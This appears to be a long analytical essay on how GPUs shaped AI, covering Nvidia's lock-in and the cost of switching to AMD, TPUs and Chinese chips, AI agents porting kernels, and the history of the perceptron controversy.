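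Intel's ETANN, released in 1989, was a chip built for neural networks. It stored 10,240 weights as electric charges and used analogue currents to do about 2 billion multiplications per second. Storing the 60,000 parameters of LeCun's 1998 network would have taken about six of these chips, and storing AlexNet's would have taken almost 6,000. The stored weights were also imprecise, and an ordinary computer had to do most of the training. Digital chips such as Adaptive Solutions' CNAPS avoided the precision problem but found few buyers, partly because interest in neural networks soon fell.

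All these machines had to compete with general-purpose chips that kept improving. Dally, Hanrahan and colleagues (2003), in *Merrimac*, calculated that the amount of arithmetic a given sum could buy grew eightfold every five years. A special chip with a tenfold advantage would lose it in about five and a half years unless its maker could afford a new design. Halfhill (2003), in *Floating Point Buoys ClearSpeed*, recalled that Weitek and other companies did well selling separate chips for floating-point arithmetic until Intel built the same function into its 486 processor.

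GPU makers could afford to develop new designs because gamers kept buying their chips. They were also lucky that, by the mid-2000s, heat and power consumption had made it hard to raise CPU clock speeds any further, so single-core programs no longer became much faster every year. ETANN and CNAPS came too early to benefit from this slowdown. Bad timing is a more plausible explanation for the failure of the neural network chips and the Connection Machine than for that of the other failed machines, although neither the chips nor the Connection Machine could have trained a network like AlexNet at a reasonable price.

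### Why Google built the TPU

In 2013 Google engineers calculated that if people used its voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech with neural networks on CPUs would require doubling the computing capacity of its data centres. The company decided to design its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and was using it by 2015. Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google reported in 2017 that it ran the company's neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as a contemporary GPU or CPU. The first TPU could only run networks that were already trained, but later versions could train them too.

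The main part of the chip is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. Each one holds a weight, multiplies it by an incoming number, adds the product to a running sum and passes the number and the sum to its neighbours. The chip can therefore use a number in 256 multiplications after reading it once. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson proposed this layout, called a systolic array, in the late 1970s, long before the first GPU, and researchers had experimental chips of this kind made through MOSIS.

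Nvidia reached a similar solution starting from graphics chips. Its 2017 Volta chip included tensor cores, units that multiply two 4×4 matrices and add the result to a third with a single instruction. Each such instruction performs 128 operations, so fetching instructions takes very little of the chip's time and energy.

The two companies' designs are good evidence that once neural networks were valuable, engineers would have built hardware for matrix multiplication whether or not they started from graphics. But we can't infer from them that neural networks would have become valuable without graphics chips, because Google designed the TPU after AlexNet, for a kind of network that researchers had developed largely on GPUs. The systolic array is more independent of this history, because Kung and Leiserson designed it to speed up matrix calculations in general.

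### Seventy times faster, or two and a half

Estimates of how much GPUs helped depend on how much faster they were than CPUs, which researchers disputed. Raina and colleagues found that a GPU trained their networks up to 72.6 times as fast as a CPU. A year later, *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) compared the two kinds of chip on 14 common calculations and found that GPUs were on average only 2.5 times as fast. Lee and colleagues worked for Intel, which sold CPUs. Both teams used Nvidia's GTX 280 GPU.

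The original timings explain most of the difference. For each training example, the method that Raina and colleagues used needs five matrix multiplications, or about $10 \times v \times h$ operations for a layer with $v$ inputs and $h$ outputs. Dividing this by their training times gives the speed each chip really achieved, in billions of operations per second:

| Size of layer | CPU (two cores) | GPU | GPU's advantage |
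|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 12 | 153 | 12.9 times |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 14 | 228 | 16.2 times |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 3.9 | 268 | 68.0 times |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 3.6 | 261 | 72.6 times |

Raina and colleagues attribute the higher figures to the GPU's efficiency with large matrices. But between the second row and the third, the GPU became only about 18% faster, while the CPU slowed to less than a third of its earlier speed. Two cores of that type could in theory perform about 50 billion operations per second, so the CPU ran at less than a tenth of its capacity on the large layers, and the published results do not show why.

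Intel's team used a newer CPU with four cores and got 94 billion operations per second on matrix multiplication, more than 90% of its theoretical maximum. The GPU reached 364 billion, or 3.9 times as many. For convolutions its advantage was 2.8 times. If the CPU had run at 94 billion operations per second on the 2,304 × 16,000 layer, the GPU's advantage there would have been about 2.9 times rather than 68. A real training program also does other work, so the CPU would probably have been slower than this, but the calculation shows that the two studies' results differ almost entirely because of how fast their CPUs ran.

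Lee and colleagues give similar reasons for the huge speedups reported in other papers, many of which had compared carefully tuned GPU programs with untuned CPU programs. In one case, a claimed 114-fold speedup fell to 5-fold after they rewrote the CPU version. In their own measurements, they left out the time needed to move data to and from the graphics card, which made the GPU look better than it would in many applications. This omission matters little for neural networks, because the parameters can stay on the card throughout training.

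The average of 2.5 is a poor guide to neural networks because it includes tasks such as sorting, at which the GPU was slower than the CPU. The same month, HPCwire's *GPU Computing II* (2010) highlighted a similar comparison by Richard Vuduc and colleagues at Georgia Tech. They found that two well-tuned quad-core CPUs could roughly match one or two GPUs, but they tested irregular scientific calculations that suit a GPU less well than large matrix multiplications do.

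Critics raised two reasonable objections to Intel's study. The blogger mrb, in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, pointed out that Intel had compared a two-year-old GPU with a recent CPU. According to HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance*, an Nvidia executive replied that getting good performance from a multi-core CPU required expertise. The second objection is important for the history of AI because a graduate student in 2009 had to choose between the programs that existed. Raina and colleagues had already used one of the fastest CPU libraries available, so for that student the GPU's speed advantage could really be 70 times.

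The smaller figure is a better guide to a history without GPUs, because people would have had a much stronger reason to write good CPU software. A factor of three or four is a fair estimate for neural networks around 2010, and perhaps somewhat more by 2012.

### AI hardware without a games market

Suppose nobody had wanted 3D games, so no company sold cheap graphics chips by the million. This would be a large change to history, and its effect would depend on what researchers used instead.

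The nearest substitute is a group of ordinary CPUs. At Intel's speed ratios, six to eight quad-core CPUs could have done the work of AlexNet's two GPUs if they could exchange data fast enough. At several hundred dollars per chip, that training run would have cost a few thousand dollars more. Two CPUs would have needed around three weeks instead of six days. If GPUs were really 70 times faster than CPUs, two CPUs would have needed 14 months, and it is hard to imagine a student attempting that.

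The winning run was only one of many, however, and a researcher who waits three weeks for each result can try far fewer designs in a year. Connecting many machines also creates engineering problems. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* describes large clusters and GPUs as two competing ways to train bigger networks, each with its own complications.

In 2012, Google trained a neural network on 16,000 CPU cores and improved image recognition well beyond the previous best result, as Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* noted that summer. So large companies could have shown the value of big neural networks without graphics chips. University groups such as Hinton's would have found it much harder, and the field might have developed inside a few companies from the start.

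Specialized parallel chips are another possible substitute, and engineers were designing them for science before neural networks became popular. Halfhill describes one, the CS301, which the British start-up ClearSpeed announced in 2003. It had 64 small processors, performed 25.6 billion operations per second and used less than 3 watts. It cost \$975, or about \$38 per billion operations per second, compared with less than \$5 for the best GeForce 6 cards, which came out the following year for around \$500. The Tokyo Institute of Technology put ClearSpeed's chips in a supercomputer in 2006, then added Nvidia GPUs to it in 2008.

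Merrimac might have been much cheaper. Its designers expected each chip to cost \$200 to manufacture and to perform 128 billion operations per second. With memory and networking, they put the parts at about \$6 per billion operations per second, close to the price of a graphics card. But they had only simulated the machine, and their estimate left out the millions of dollars needed to develop the chip. Stanford never built Merrimac. Ian Buck and William Dally worked on the project and then took many of its ideas to Nvidia, where gamers were already paying for the hardware.

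These projects weaken the objection that a world unable to make GPUs would also have been unable to make other accelerators. By 2003 engineers knew how to design parallel chips for general calculation. Games mainly supplied the customers, and without gamers somebody else would have had to buy enough chips to bring the price down. Scientists and the military were probably too small a market, but Google was large enough. The cost of running speech recognition on CPUs would still have given Google a reason to design a chip, if someone had first trained networks good enough to be worth running.

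The much larger advantage that GPUs have over CPUs today is less a result of gaming. Dally and colleagues report that the speed at which a single Nvidia GPU could run neural networks rose 317-fold between 2012 and 2020, mostly because of low-precision numbers and special instructions that Nvidia added for AI. Another chipmaker could have added the same features to a parallel chip that was not developed from graphics hardware, once there were enough buyers for neural network chips.

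## How costly it is to leave Nvidia's chips and software

Other companies now sell chips that can train and run neural networks, but Nvidia still supplies most of the world's AI compute. Customers are locked in only if they stay because leaving would cost too much. Some stay because Nvidia's chips are better for their purposes, or because no other supplier can deliver enough chips.

### Nvidia's share of AI compute

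Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips made up about 65% of the world's cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google's TPUs about 18%. The same data show Nvidia with 100% in early 2022, partly because Epoch AI has tracked TPUs only since 2023, although Google had been using them since 2015. Nvidia's share has probably fallen since early 2022, but by less than the 35 percentage points these figures suggest.

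Google's share may have grown since then. Epoch AI counts roughly 800,000 TPUs in Broadcom's shipments for the third quarter of 2026. Together they had about a tenth as much computing power as all the AI chips in the world in May 2026. But the whole market is growing, so these sales may not have come at Nvidia's expense. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training into inference (running a trained model for users).

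Even Google, which designs its own chips (TPUs), buys Nvidia's. One industry analyst cited by Epoch AI attributes this to a shortage of TPUs, which is a supply problem rather than lock-in. Google also rents computers to customers, and Nvidia's chips are the most popular choice among them. A cloud company that stopped offering Nvidia's chips could lose those customers, even if its own engineers were happy to use something else.

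### What a customer has to replace

The most detailed public account of a move away from Nvidia comes from Meta. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, explain how engineers at Meta and AMD adapted Meta's recommendation models, which predict what users will click on, to train on AMD's MI350X. They compare it with Nvidia's B200, a chip of the same generation:

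| | AMD MI350X | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed on 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 2,300 | 2,250 |
| Memory | 288 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | 8 | 8 |
| Connection to other GPUs in the same machine (billion bytes per second) | 538 | 900 |
| Power limit at Meta | 1,000 W | 750 W |

The two chips have almost the same peak speed and memory bandwidth, so if a program runs several times slower on one of them, the software is a likely cause.

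Kernels are the first things to replace. AMD provides tools that translate CUDA code into its own equivalent, and most translated programs work, but they may be slow. AMD's chips run threads in groups of 64, while Nvidia's use groups of 32. The MI350X also consists of eight smaller chips that have to coordinate when many threads update the same number. On kernels with many of these updates, it can be more than ten times slower than Nvidia's B200.

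One of Meta's kernels sent about a million updates to a single shared counter. The engineers changed it so that each block of 1,024 threads added up its own total first, which cut the number of updates to about a thousand. In a test where a tenth of the inputs needed counting, the kernel's running time on the same chip fell from 9.0 to 2.1 milliseconds.

Libraries have to choose a kernel for each matrix multiplication. A GPU divides the result into tiles and shares them among its compute units. The B200 has 148 units and the MI350X has 256, so a result split into 148 equal tiles would occupy the whole B200 but leave 108 of the MI350X's units idle. AMD's library therefore needs different settings. Each of Meta's models involves thousands of matrix shapes, too many to tune one by one. The engineers used a formula that estimates how long each way of splitting the work would take, and its choices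 ran at 93% of the speed of the best ones found by exhaustive search.

Even so, matrix multiplication took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the AMD chip. Part of this gap comes from the hardware, because the MI350X has no circuits for the TF32 number format and has to emulate it with three multiplications. Zhang and colleagues attribute another part to Nvidia's more mature software library, especially for irregular matrix shapes.

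Most researchers work in a framework such as PyTorch. A framework can make switching easier by letting the same program run on several kinds of chip, but its developers also made some choices with one chip in mind. PyTorch's compiler relied on rules of thumb that engineers had refined on Nvidia's chips for years. After Meta's changes, the kernels it generated for transformers were still 30% slower on AMD's MI350X.

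Training on many chips also requires software that moves data between them. AMD's communication library was at first half as fast as Nvidia's, partly because it wrote data in pieces of 128 bytes, which AMD's memory system had to split in two. Using smaller pieces made some operations twice as fast, and with other improvements the library came within 10–15% of Nvidia's speed. Nvidia's B200 also has faster connections, an advantage AMD can't remove by changing its software.

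Finally, engineers need tools for finding out why a training run has slowed down or failed. Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong number without crashing, is a particularly awkward fault. Meta built a check that compares the GPUs in a machine and takes the machine out of use if one gives a different result from the rest. The check caught more than twice as many of these faults as AMD's tool. The failure rate of training runs on AMD chips has more than halved from its peak and is approaching the rate on Nvidia's, but it is still higher.

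All these layers can produce increasing returns. A kernel that one customer writes for Nvidia's chips can be useful to the next, and a company with more chips in use will discover rare faults sooner. Trained engineers have a similar effect. *Air Street Press' State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counts how often research papers name particular AI chips, and Nvidia remains the default. Students who learn from the code behind those papers will mostly learn to use Nvidia's products, which makes those products a better purchase for their future employers. Typists trained on QWERTY increased demand for QWERTY machines in the same way.

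### How well the AMD chips performed

Zhang and colleagues compared AMD's MI350X with Nvidia's B200 on ten models that Meta uses in its products. Each pair of runs used the same batch size and the same number of GPUs, from 8 to 128. The MI350X ran at 82% to 130% of the B200's speed, with a geometric mean of 101.2%. It was slower on six models and faster on four.

This equality depends on Meta's data centres, which cool both chips with air. Meta therefore limits the B200 to 750 watts instead of the standard 1,000. Assuming both chips used all the power Meta allowed them, the MI350X did about 24% less work per unit of electricity. Meta still buys the MI350X because it costs less overall, and electricity is a small part of that cost.

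After getting the programs to run, the engineers also had to make them faster. For one model that ranks posts, later improvements made training 1.5 times as fast as the direct port. The paper lists 58 authors but doesn't estimate the total engineering time. AMD's chips can benefit from increasing returns too, because the engineers added their improvements to PyTorch and other open-source software, so later customers should need less engineering time.

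Some of the improvement came from redesigning models to use the MI350X's larger memory. In one case, Meta increased the number of attention layers from 8 to 20 and got slightly better predictions. The larger model fits on the AMD chips but would need additional B200s, so moving back to Nvidia would now be more expensive.

These results are good evidence that a company with Meta's resources can train on AMD chips without losing speed, but they are weaker evidence about large language models. Language models use fewer kinds of kernel, which should make them easier to port, but developers train them on far more chips, so slow communication between chips would do more damage. Meta has trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs but has left a full account of their performance for later.

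### Kernels written by AI

AI has reduced the work of moving code off Nvidia's chips. Meta uses AI agents to compile translated code, read the error messages and fix the problems until it works. Other agents find slow kernels and rewrite them with methods that have helped before. On dozens of kernels, they succeeded more than 80% of the time and cut development time by about a factor of ten. One kernel had taken twice as long on AMD's MI350X as on Nvidia's B200. After an agent rewrote it, it ran 15–20% faster than on the B200, and the whole model trained 25% faster.

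Anthropic has reported an even larger time saving. It told investors in a presentation before its stock market launch that its model Claude Mythos Preview had adapted software to AMD's MI355X in about three days, compared with up to 12 months by the usual method (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*). The model ported or wrote nearly all the kernels.

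According to 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), a Chinese news report, a note in the presentation limited the claim to prompt processing for a single Anthropic model. Prompt processing is the step in running a model where it reads the user's text before it starts to answer. Training also requires kernels for the backward pass, software that updates the parameters, and frequent communication among many GPUs. The comparison with 6 to 12 months is based on earlier experience with new chips, not on a second team doing the same task by hand.

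Anthropic also started from an unusually good position, since it already ran models on Google's TPUs and so had experience working without CUDA. And it had reasons to present the result favourably. AMD is due to supply it with chips that use up to 2 gigawatts of power and may invest up to \$5 billion in it (James, 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*). AMD's *News Highlights* confirm the size of the order and add that the two companies will use Claude to speed up the development of AMD's software.

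A second account of the work also comes from Anthropic. Tom Brown, its head of compute, told an AMD conference in July 2026 that the team had expected a big project. Instead, one engineer left Claude to get a model running on the MI355X over a weekend, and by Monday they had a chart of its performance rising steadily (李, *一周末打通AMD全套适配*). His account makes it more believable that the work took only days, but it is still unclear how the final speed compared with that of an Nvidia chip.

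Independent tests confirm that software can greatly affect the performance of AMD's chips. In *SemiAnalysis' AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*, a chip research firm tested the MI355X on a Chinese language model. A single software change in March 2026 raised the chip's maximum output 7.7-fold. With a fixed number of simultaneous users, the speed for each user rose from 6.6 to 78.9 tokens per second. A customer who had tried the chip in February could easily have blamed the hardware for the slow speed. *SemiAnalysis' AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* found that output per chip on another Chinese model rose up to 19-fold in three months.

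Nvidia's software has improved as well. In 2025 SemiAnalysis judged that AMD's communication library was improving but falling further behind Nvidia's, and that AMD lacked good support for several ways of dividing up inference work. In a post about MiniMax-M3, a model released in 2026, AMD acknowledged that it took an early lead in speed but Nvidia "caught up fast".

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a harder benchmark that imitates AI agents writing code, with many rounds of work and texts of up to a million tokens. The benchmark runs on more than 1,000 chips. The paper praised both Nvidia's and AMD's results, but found that in specific comparisons Nvidia did very well on many leading models, while AMD did well on some. Within months, programmers used the benchmark to guide more than 70 improvements to open-source inference software. Some of that software runs on both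 companies' chips, so both benefit from part of this work.

Coding agents can also write kernels for Nvidia, so they will narrow the gap only if they help AMD more. That is plausible because more of AMD's software still needs tuning. Another reason, according to SemiAnalysis, is that AMD has published the source code of its compiler and most of its kernels, so an agent can read and change them. But if agents make every chip easier to program, they will make it easier to leave Nvidia even if Nvidia's software stays ahead.

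### Why size matters

A company gains by switching if

$$d \times C > E + L,$$

where $C$ is what it would spend on Nvidia's chips, $d$ is the fraction it would save with another supplier, $E$ is the cost of the engineering and $L$ is the loss from delays and lower speed.

Suppose 50 engineers, at \$500,000 each, need a year to move a company's software off Nvidia's chips. The move would cost \$25 million. By August 2024, Google had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for about \$15 billion, according to a report that Epoch AI cites. On an order of that size, a saving of less than 0.2% would pay for the engineers. A start-up that spends \$10 million on chips could not recover the cost even if the new chips were free.

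Delay can cost much more than engineering. If \$15 billion of chips have a useful life of four years and stand idle for six months, their owner loses about \$1.9 billion of their value, 75 times what the engineers cost. A sensible company would adapt its software on a few chips before the rest arrived, but it could still lose several months if problems appeared only at full scale. Finishing in three days instead of a year would therefore be valuable mainly for the time saved. For a small company, the saving on engineers could also make switching affordable for the first time.

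Nvidia's five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. The cost of writing new software is probably too small to explain why companies of that size keep buying from Nvidia. Supply is a better explanation, together with demand from smaller companies that rent chips from these large customers and want CUDA. The smaller companies' lock-in can keep the large ones buying from Nvidia.

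### Contracts and supply

A buyer of AI chips may have to commit to an order a year or more before receiving them. Anthropic's first gigawatt of AMD chips, for example, is due in the first half of 2027, about a year after the announcement. Large orders can also bring increasing returns, because they spread the cost of designing a chip over more sales and give its maker a reason to reserve factory capacity. A smaller rival may then be unable to deliver enough chips even if its design is just as good.

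But contracts can tie a customer to any supplier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that about \$400 billion of Anthropic's commitments to buy compute depend on TPUs. In the same week of October 2026, OpenAI said that it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first large cloud company apart from Google to offer them. These deals reduce the companies' dependence on Nvidia, but Anthropic's commitments could make it harder for the company to leave Google later, however easy it becomes to rewrite kernels.

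A supplier can win back a customer after a failed product. Microsoft dropped AMD after its MI300X chip because of unreliable memory and poor software, then skipped the next two versions, according to SemiAnalysis. Microsoft has since announced that it will use the MI455X. Faults in the product explain its original decision better than lock-in does, although AMD's software might have been better if more customers had used it.

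### China's separate path

American export controls are fairly close to an experiment on lock-in, because since 2022 they have barred Chinese companies from buying most of Nvidia's best chips. If CUDA were indispensable, those companies would have struggled to use anything else.

Many Chinese buyers have switched from Nvidia. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and its market share there fell to 34%. Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86%, for a share of 28%. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) takes these figures from a Reuters report on data from the market research firm IDC. They measure the number of chips, not computing power, so a slow chip counts as much as a fast one.

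Accelerators that are not GPUs outsold GPUs in China for the first time, by 1.016 million to 991,000. Huawei and three other Chinese companies made 95% of the non-GPU chips. Like Google's TPU, these chips succeeded without being derived from graphics hardware, but both came after the neural networks that researchers had developed on GPUs.

Despite the export controls, Chinese developers could also legally buy chips that ran CUDA for all but about four months between late 2022 and April 2025. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia made chips that complied with the controls, selling the A800 and H800 in China from late 2022 until October 2023 and the much weaker H20 from February 2024 until April 2025. These chips ran the same software as Nvidia's others and made up around 15% of its sales while they were legal.

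Nvidia chips have reached Chinese developers in other ways. Some companies bought A100s before the controls began, and smugglers have brought in other chips, which Epoch AI does not try to count in its estimates for China. Companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, which do not appear among shipments to China. So a good Chinese model is not by itself evidence that Huawei's hardware can replace Nvidia's. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention to Chinese AI, on Nvidia H800s.

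Huawei's own work is more direct evidence. The company has a counterpart to CUDA called CANN, and in 2025 its engineers described training a large language model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. This showed that someone could train a large model without Nvidia. But Huawei had designed both the chips and the software, so an outside developer with the same chips might have found training much harder.

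The separation between Chinese and foreign hardware has not yet produced an obviously different kind of AI. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from February 2026, combines attention with layers that keep a running summary of the text, a mixture that designers elsewhere also use. SemiAnalysis had the model running on an AMD chip four days after its release. Chinese and foreign researchers still share ideas and, in many cases, Nvidia's chips, so they may not have been separate enough, or for long enough, to diverge.

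China's experience is mostly evidence about the cost of switching today. A large market can move much of its buying away from Nvidia within a few years, but in China's case the American government restricted sales of Nvidia's chips and the Chinese government subsidised the alternatives. Nobody has published how much of Chinese companies' engineering time the move took or how much it slowed their research, so it is hard to say how many of them would have switched if Nvidia's chips had remained freely available.

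### Which degree of path dependence

Nvidia's early investment in CUDA still affects what people buy, and several of the layers built on CUDA improve with use. This is enough to show first-degree path dependence, in which an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. AMD's chips can now match Nvidia's on some work, but many customers have software, staff and habits that still make it easier to stay with Nvidia.

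There is a reasonable case for second-degree path dependence, in which people choose sensibly but later regret it. Researchers who adopted CUDA around 2010 had little reason to worry about the price of chips that did not exist yet. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about \$6,400 to produce, while Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said it would sell for \$30,000 to \$40,000. If researchers had adopted an open standard such as OpenCL, stronger competition might have kept prices lower. But the production cost excludes the cost of developing the chip and its software, and a shortage would raise prices even without lock-in. The open standard might also have developed more slowly without one company paying for it.

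Third-degree path dependence would require a better option that people knew about and could feasibly have chosen. The evidence does not show that such an option existed for the market as a whole. Staying with Nvidia was sensible when AMD's chips and software were unreliable, and the largest buyers worked to create better options. Google built its own chips, and Meta helped fix AMD's software. AMD's planned investment in Anthropic resembles the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis proposed, in which the owner of a rival technology pays early customers to adopt it.

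A smaller customer, such as a laboratory that depends on a few CUDA programs, might know that another chip would be cheaper but be unable to afford the switch. Whether staying with Nvidia counts as an avoidable mistake depends on whether such laboratories could have shared the cost of the new software, as open-source projects and AI-written kernels increasingly allow.

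## How research communities dropped neural networks and returned to them

Like a company that leaves Nvidia, a research field that leaves its main method has to rewrite its software, but it also has to find new teachers, reviewers and funders. AI researchers gave up on neural networks twice, and both times the eventual return depended on a few people who had kept working on them.

### How a field reinforces its choices

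Success on one problem can lead researchers to commit to a whole type of model. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) describe how researchers then pick problems on which their favourite model is still weak and try to solve them by adjusting its details instead of switching to another model. Researchers also build what the model needs, which for neural networks meant large datasets, fast chips and software for backpropagation. These adjustments and tools make the model a better choice for the next researcher.

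Careers have a similar effect. Students learn the method their supervisors use, and some of them later review papers, award grants and hire colleagues. A paper on a popular method also has more potential readers to cite it. One language researcher interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues said that anyone trying to break the paradigm would get bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". More of the interviewees blamed the field's rapid growth, which has left much of the reviewing to junior people who know only recent work.

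Fishman and Hancox-Li describe the problem as a trade-off between exploring alternatives and exploiting what already works. Each time a field uses its usual method, the tools and skills for that method improve, so exploring alternatives takes relatively more effort.

Suppose a year's work on the usual method reliably produces an advance worth 1 unit, and the researcher gets all the credit. A year on an unusual method has a 5% chance of a breakthrough worth 100 units, so its average value to the field is 5. But other people will do most of the follow-up work, and if the discoverer gets a tenth of the credit, the average personal reward is 0.5. A researcher who wants credit will choose the usual method, although the field would gain five times as much from the unusual one. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) reviews several economic models with this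 kind of result. If the chance of a breakthrough were 0.5%, the usual method would be better for both the researcher and the field. Nobody knows such chances in advance.

Exploiting an established method also tends to yield less over time. Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees recalled a cycle in which an important paper sets off a wave of easy applications. When the easy results are gone, people study the method's flaws and try new designs until one of them starts another wave. The cycle can continue only if some people still have the skills to explore new designs and are paid to do so.

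### What Minsky and Papert proved

Frank Rosenblatt's first perceptron machine had 400 light sensors in a square grid, 512 "association units" and 8 output units. Each association unit had fixed connections to at most 40 sensors. Training changed only the weights between the association units and the output units. Rosenblatt had shown that if some set of weights could solve a classification problem, training would find one in a finite number of steps. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, at MIT, studied which problems no set of weights could solve.

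The simplest example is the exclusive-or, where the output should be on if exactly one of two inputs is on. Connect both inputs directly to an output unit that switches on when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The weights would have to satisfy

$$w_1 > \theta, \quad w_2 > \theta, \quad 0 \le \theta, \quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta.$$

The first two conditions give $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ isn't negative, the sum is greater than $\theta$, which contradicts the last condition. One extra unit between the inputs and the output can solve the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the sum. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the output is correct for every pair of inputs.

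Researchers knew of problems with perceptrons before Minsky and Papert published their critique in 1969. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) found the exclusive-or problem in a review from 1961, and Rosenblatt had published a list of fifteen unsolved problems with perceptrons in 1962. Minsky and Papert proved much more general limits.

Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of active sensors is odd or even (parity) only if at least one association unit takes input from every sensor. Another of their theorems concerns connectedness, which means telling whether all the active points belong to a single figure. The number of points that a unit must take input from grows with the size of the grid, and is already in the hundreds on a 100-by-100 grid. The perceptron was attractive because it combined many simple local observations,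 which a unit that takes input from most of the picture does not provide.

The proof is easy to follow for a perceptron whose units each see only a small patch. Take a long figure in two pieces. A change at its left end would join the pieces, and so would a change at its right end, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. Let $s$ be the perceptron's total for the original figure, where a positive total means "connected", and let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts that the left and right changes add. No unit sees both ends, so the effect of making both changes is just $a + b$. To get the first three figures right, the perceptron needs

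$$s \le 0, \quad s + a > 0, \quad s + b > 0.$$

The second condition means $a$ is positive, so $s + a + b$ is positive too. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies the last figure as connected.

Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary computer program could solve both problems easily, with very little memory. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people can't see parity or connectedness at a glance either. For example, nobody can tell by looking whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The cover of Minsky and Papert's book showed two patterns, one connected and one not, and it was almost impossible to see which was which. Block also objected that Rosenblatt's group had always treated the simple perceptron as a first step.

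The book contained no comparable theorem for networks with more than one trainable layer. It offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and described confirming or rejecting that judgement as an important research problem.

### How the debate ended

Many readers nevertheless came to believe that Minsky and Papert had proved that neural networks in general were a dead end. Minsky encouraged this belief in an interview published in 1981, when he said that there had been thousands of papers on perceptrons, but "our book put a stop to those". Liu (2023) recalls in *Reading Perceptrons* that by 1994 Minsky was joking that the book was "often cited but never read".

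Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, and by their accounts the crisis came several years before the book. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group could train one layer of weights but not two. Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 they moved to adaptive filters, where their one-layer training rule worked very well and later became standard in modems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had the same difficulty with its own machine and was running out of money. It hired one of Minsky's students, who taught its members LISP. The group then used symbolic methods to build Shakey, a well-known robot.

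Rosenblatt was still planning a perceptron that could see, hear and speak. His main supporter was the Office of Naval Research, which typically had \$40,000 or \$50,000 for a project. ARPA (later DARPA) could spend millions but had chosen symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared. But one of Rosenblatt's colleagues at Cornell remembered larger grants that disappeared only when Congress, in the budget for 1970, required military research to have direct military uses. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

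Minsky and Papert began work on *Perceptrons* around 1963, and Papert later acknowledged that they did so partly to stop money and effort from going into perceptrons. Their arguments circulated for years before the book was published, so they may have influenced the field before then. Minsky had also been a consultant to the Stanford Research Institute.

Olazaran argues that the debate ended because one side had more allies. Symbolic AI had ARPA's money, the best access to computers and a supply of students, while most of its opponents had left. In a journal article, Olazaran attributes the "official" reading of the book to symbolic AI's growth and its need for legitimacy. In a 1976 paper, for example, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their approach. This evidence was weak if competing hypotheses were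 missing partly because nobody would fund work on them.

This explains well how people came to treat a theorem about single-layer networks as a verdict on all neural networks. But Olazaran also argues that a position's technical superiority results from winning such a debate and so can't explain the win. His own interviews suggest otherwise. Widrow's group wanted to train two layers and couldn't, and more allies would not have made its training rules work.

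### Whether slow machines were to blame

Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought that even with more money "the means of implementation were not there". Yuxi Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy* likewise attributes the decline of neural network research to technical limits on network size, and its revival in the 1980s to backpropagation. A computer engineer commenting on the essay argues that electronics were too expensive, because a neural network has to fetch every weight for each answer, while an ordinary program can reuse one small circuit. Another commenter replies that several successful networks of later decades had only about 20,000 weights, which might have been feasible in the 1960s.

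Widrow's group lacked a training rule rather than computer time, so slow machines can't fully explain why researchers dropped neural networks. A faster computer would have let the group test more rules, but they would still have had to work out which ones to try. Hardware probably did more harm by giving symbolic AI an advantage. Early neural networks stored their weights in analogue parts, but from about 1965 most customers preferred digital computers, which ran symbolic programs well.

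### How a minority survived

In the 1970s, work on neural networks continued mostly outside the main centres of AI, and often outside the United States. Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw worked on them in Europe, Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, and Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States. Many of them studied brains or memory rather than intelligent machines, so their funding didn't depend on the opinion of AI researchers. They kept the field going until the 1980s, when backpropagation helped a group of researchers interested in human cognition bring it back into AI.

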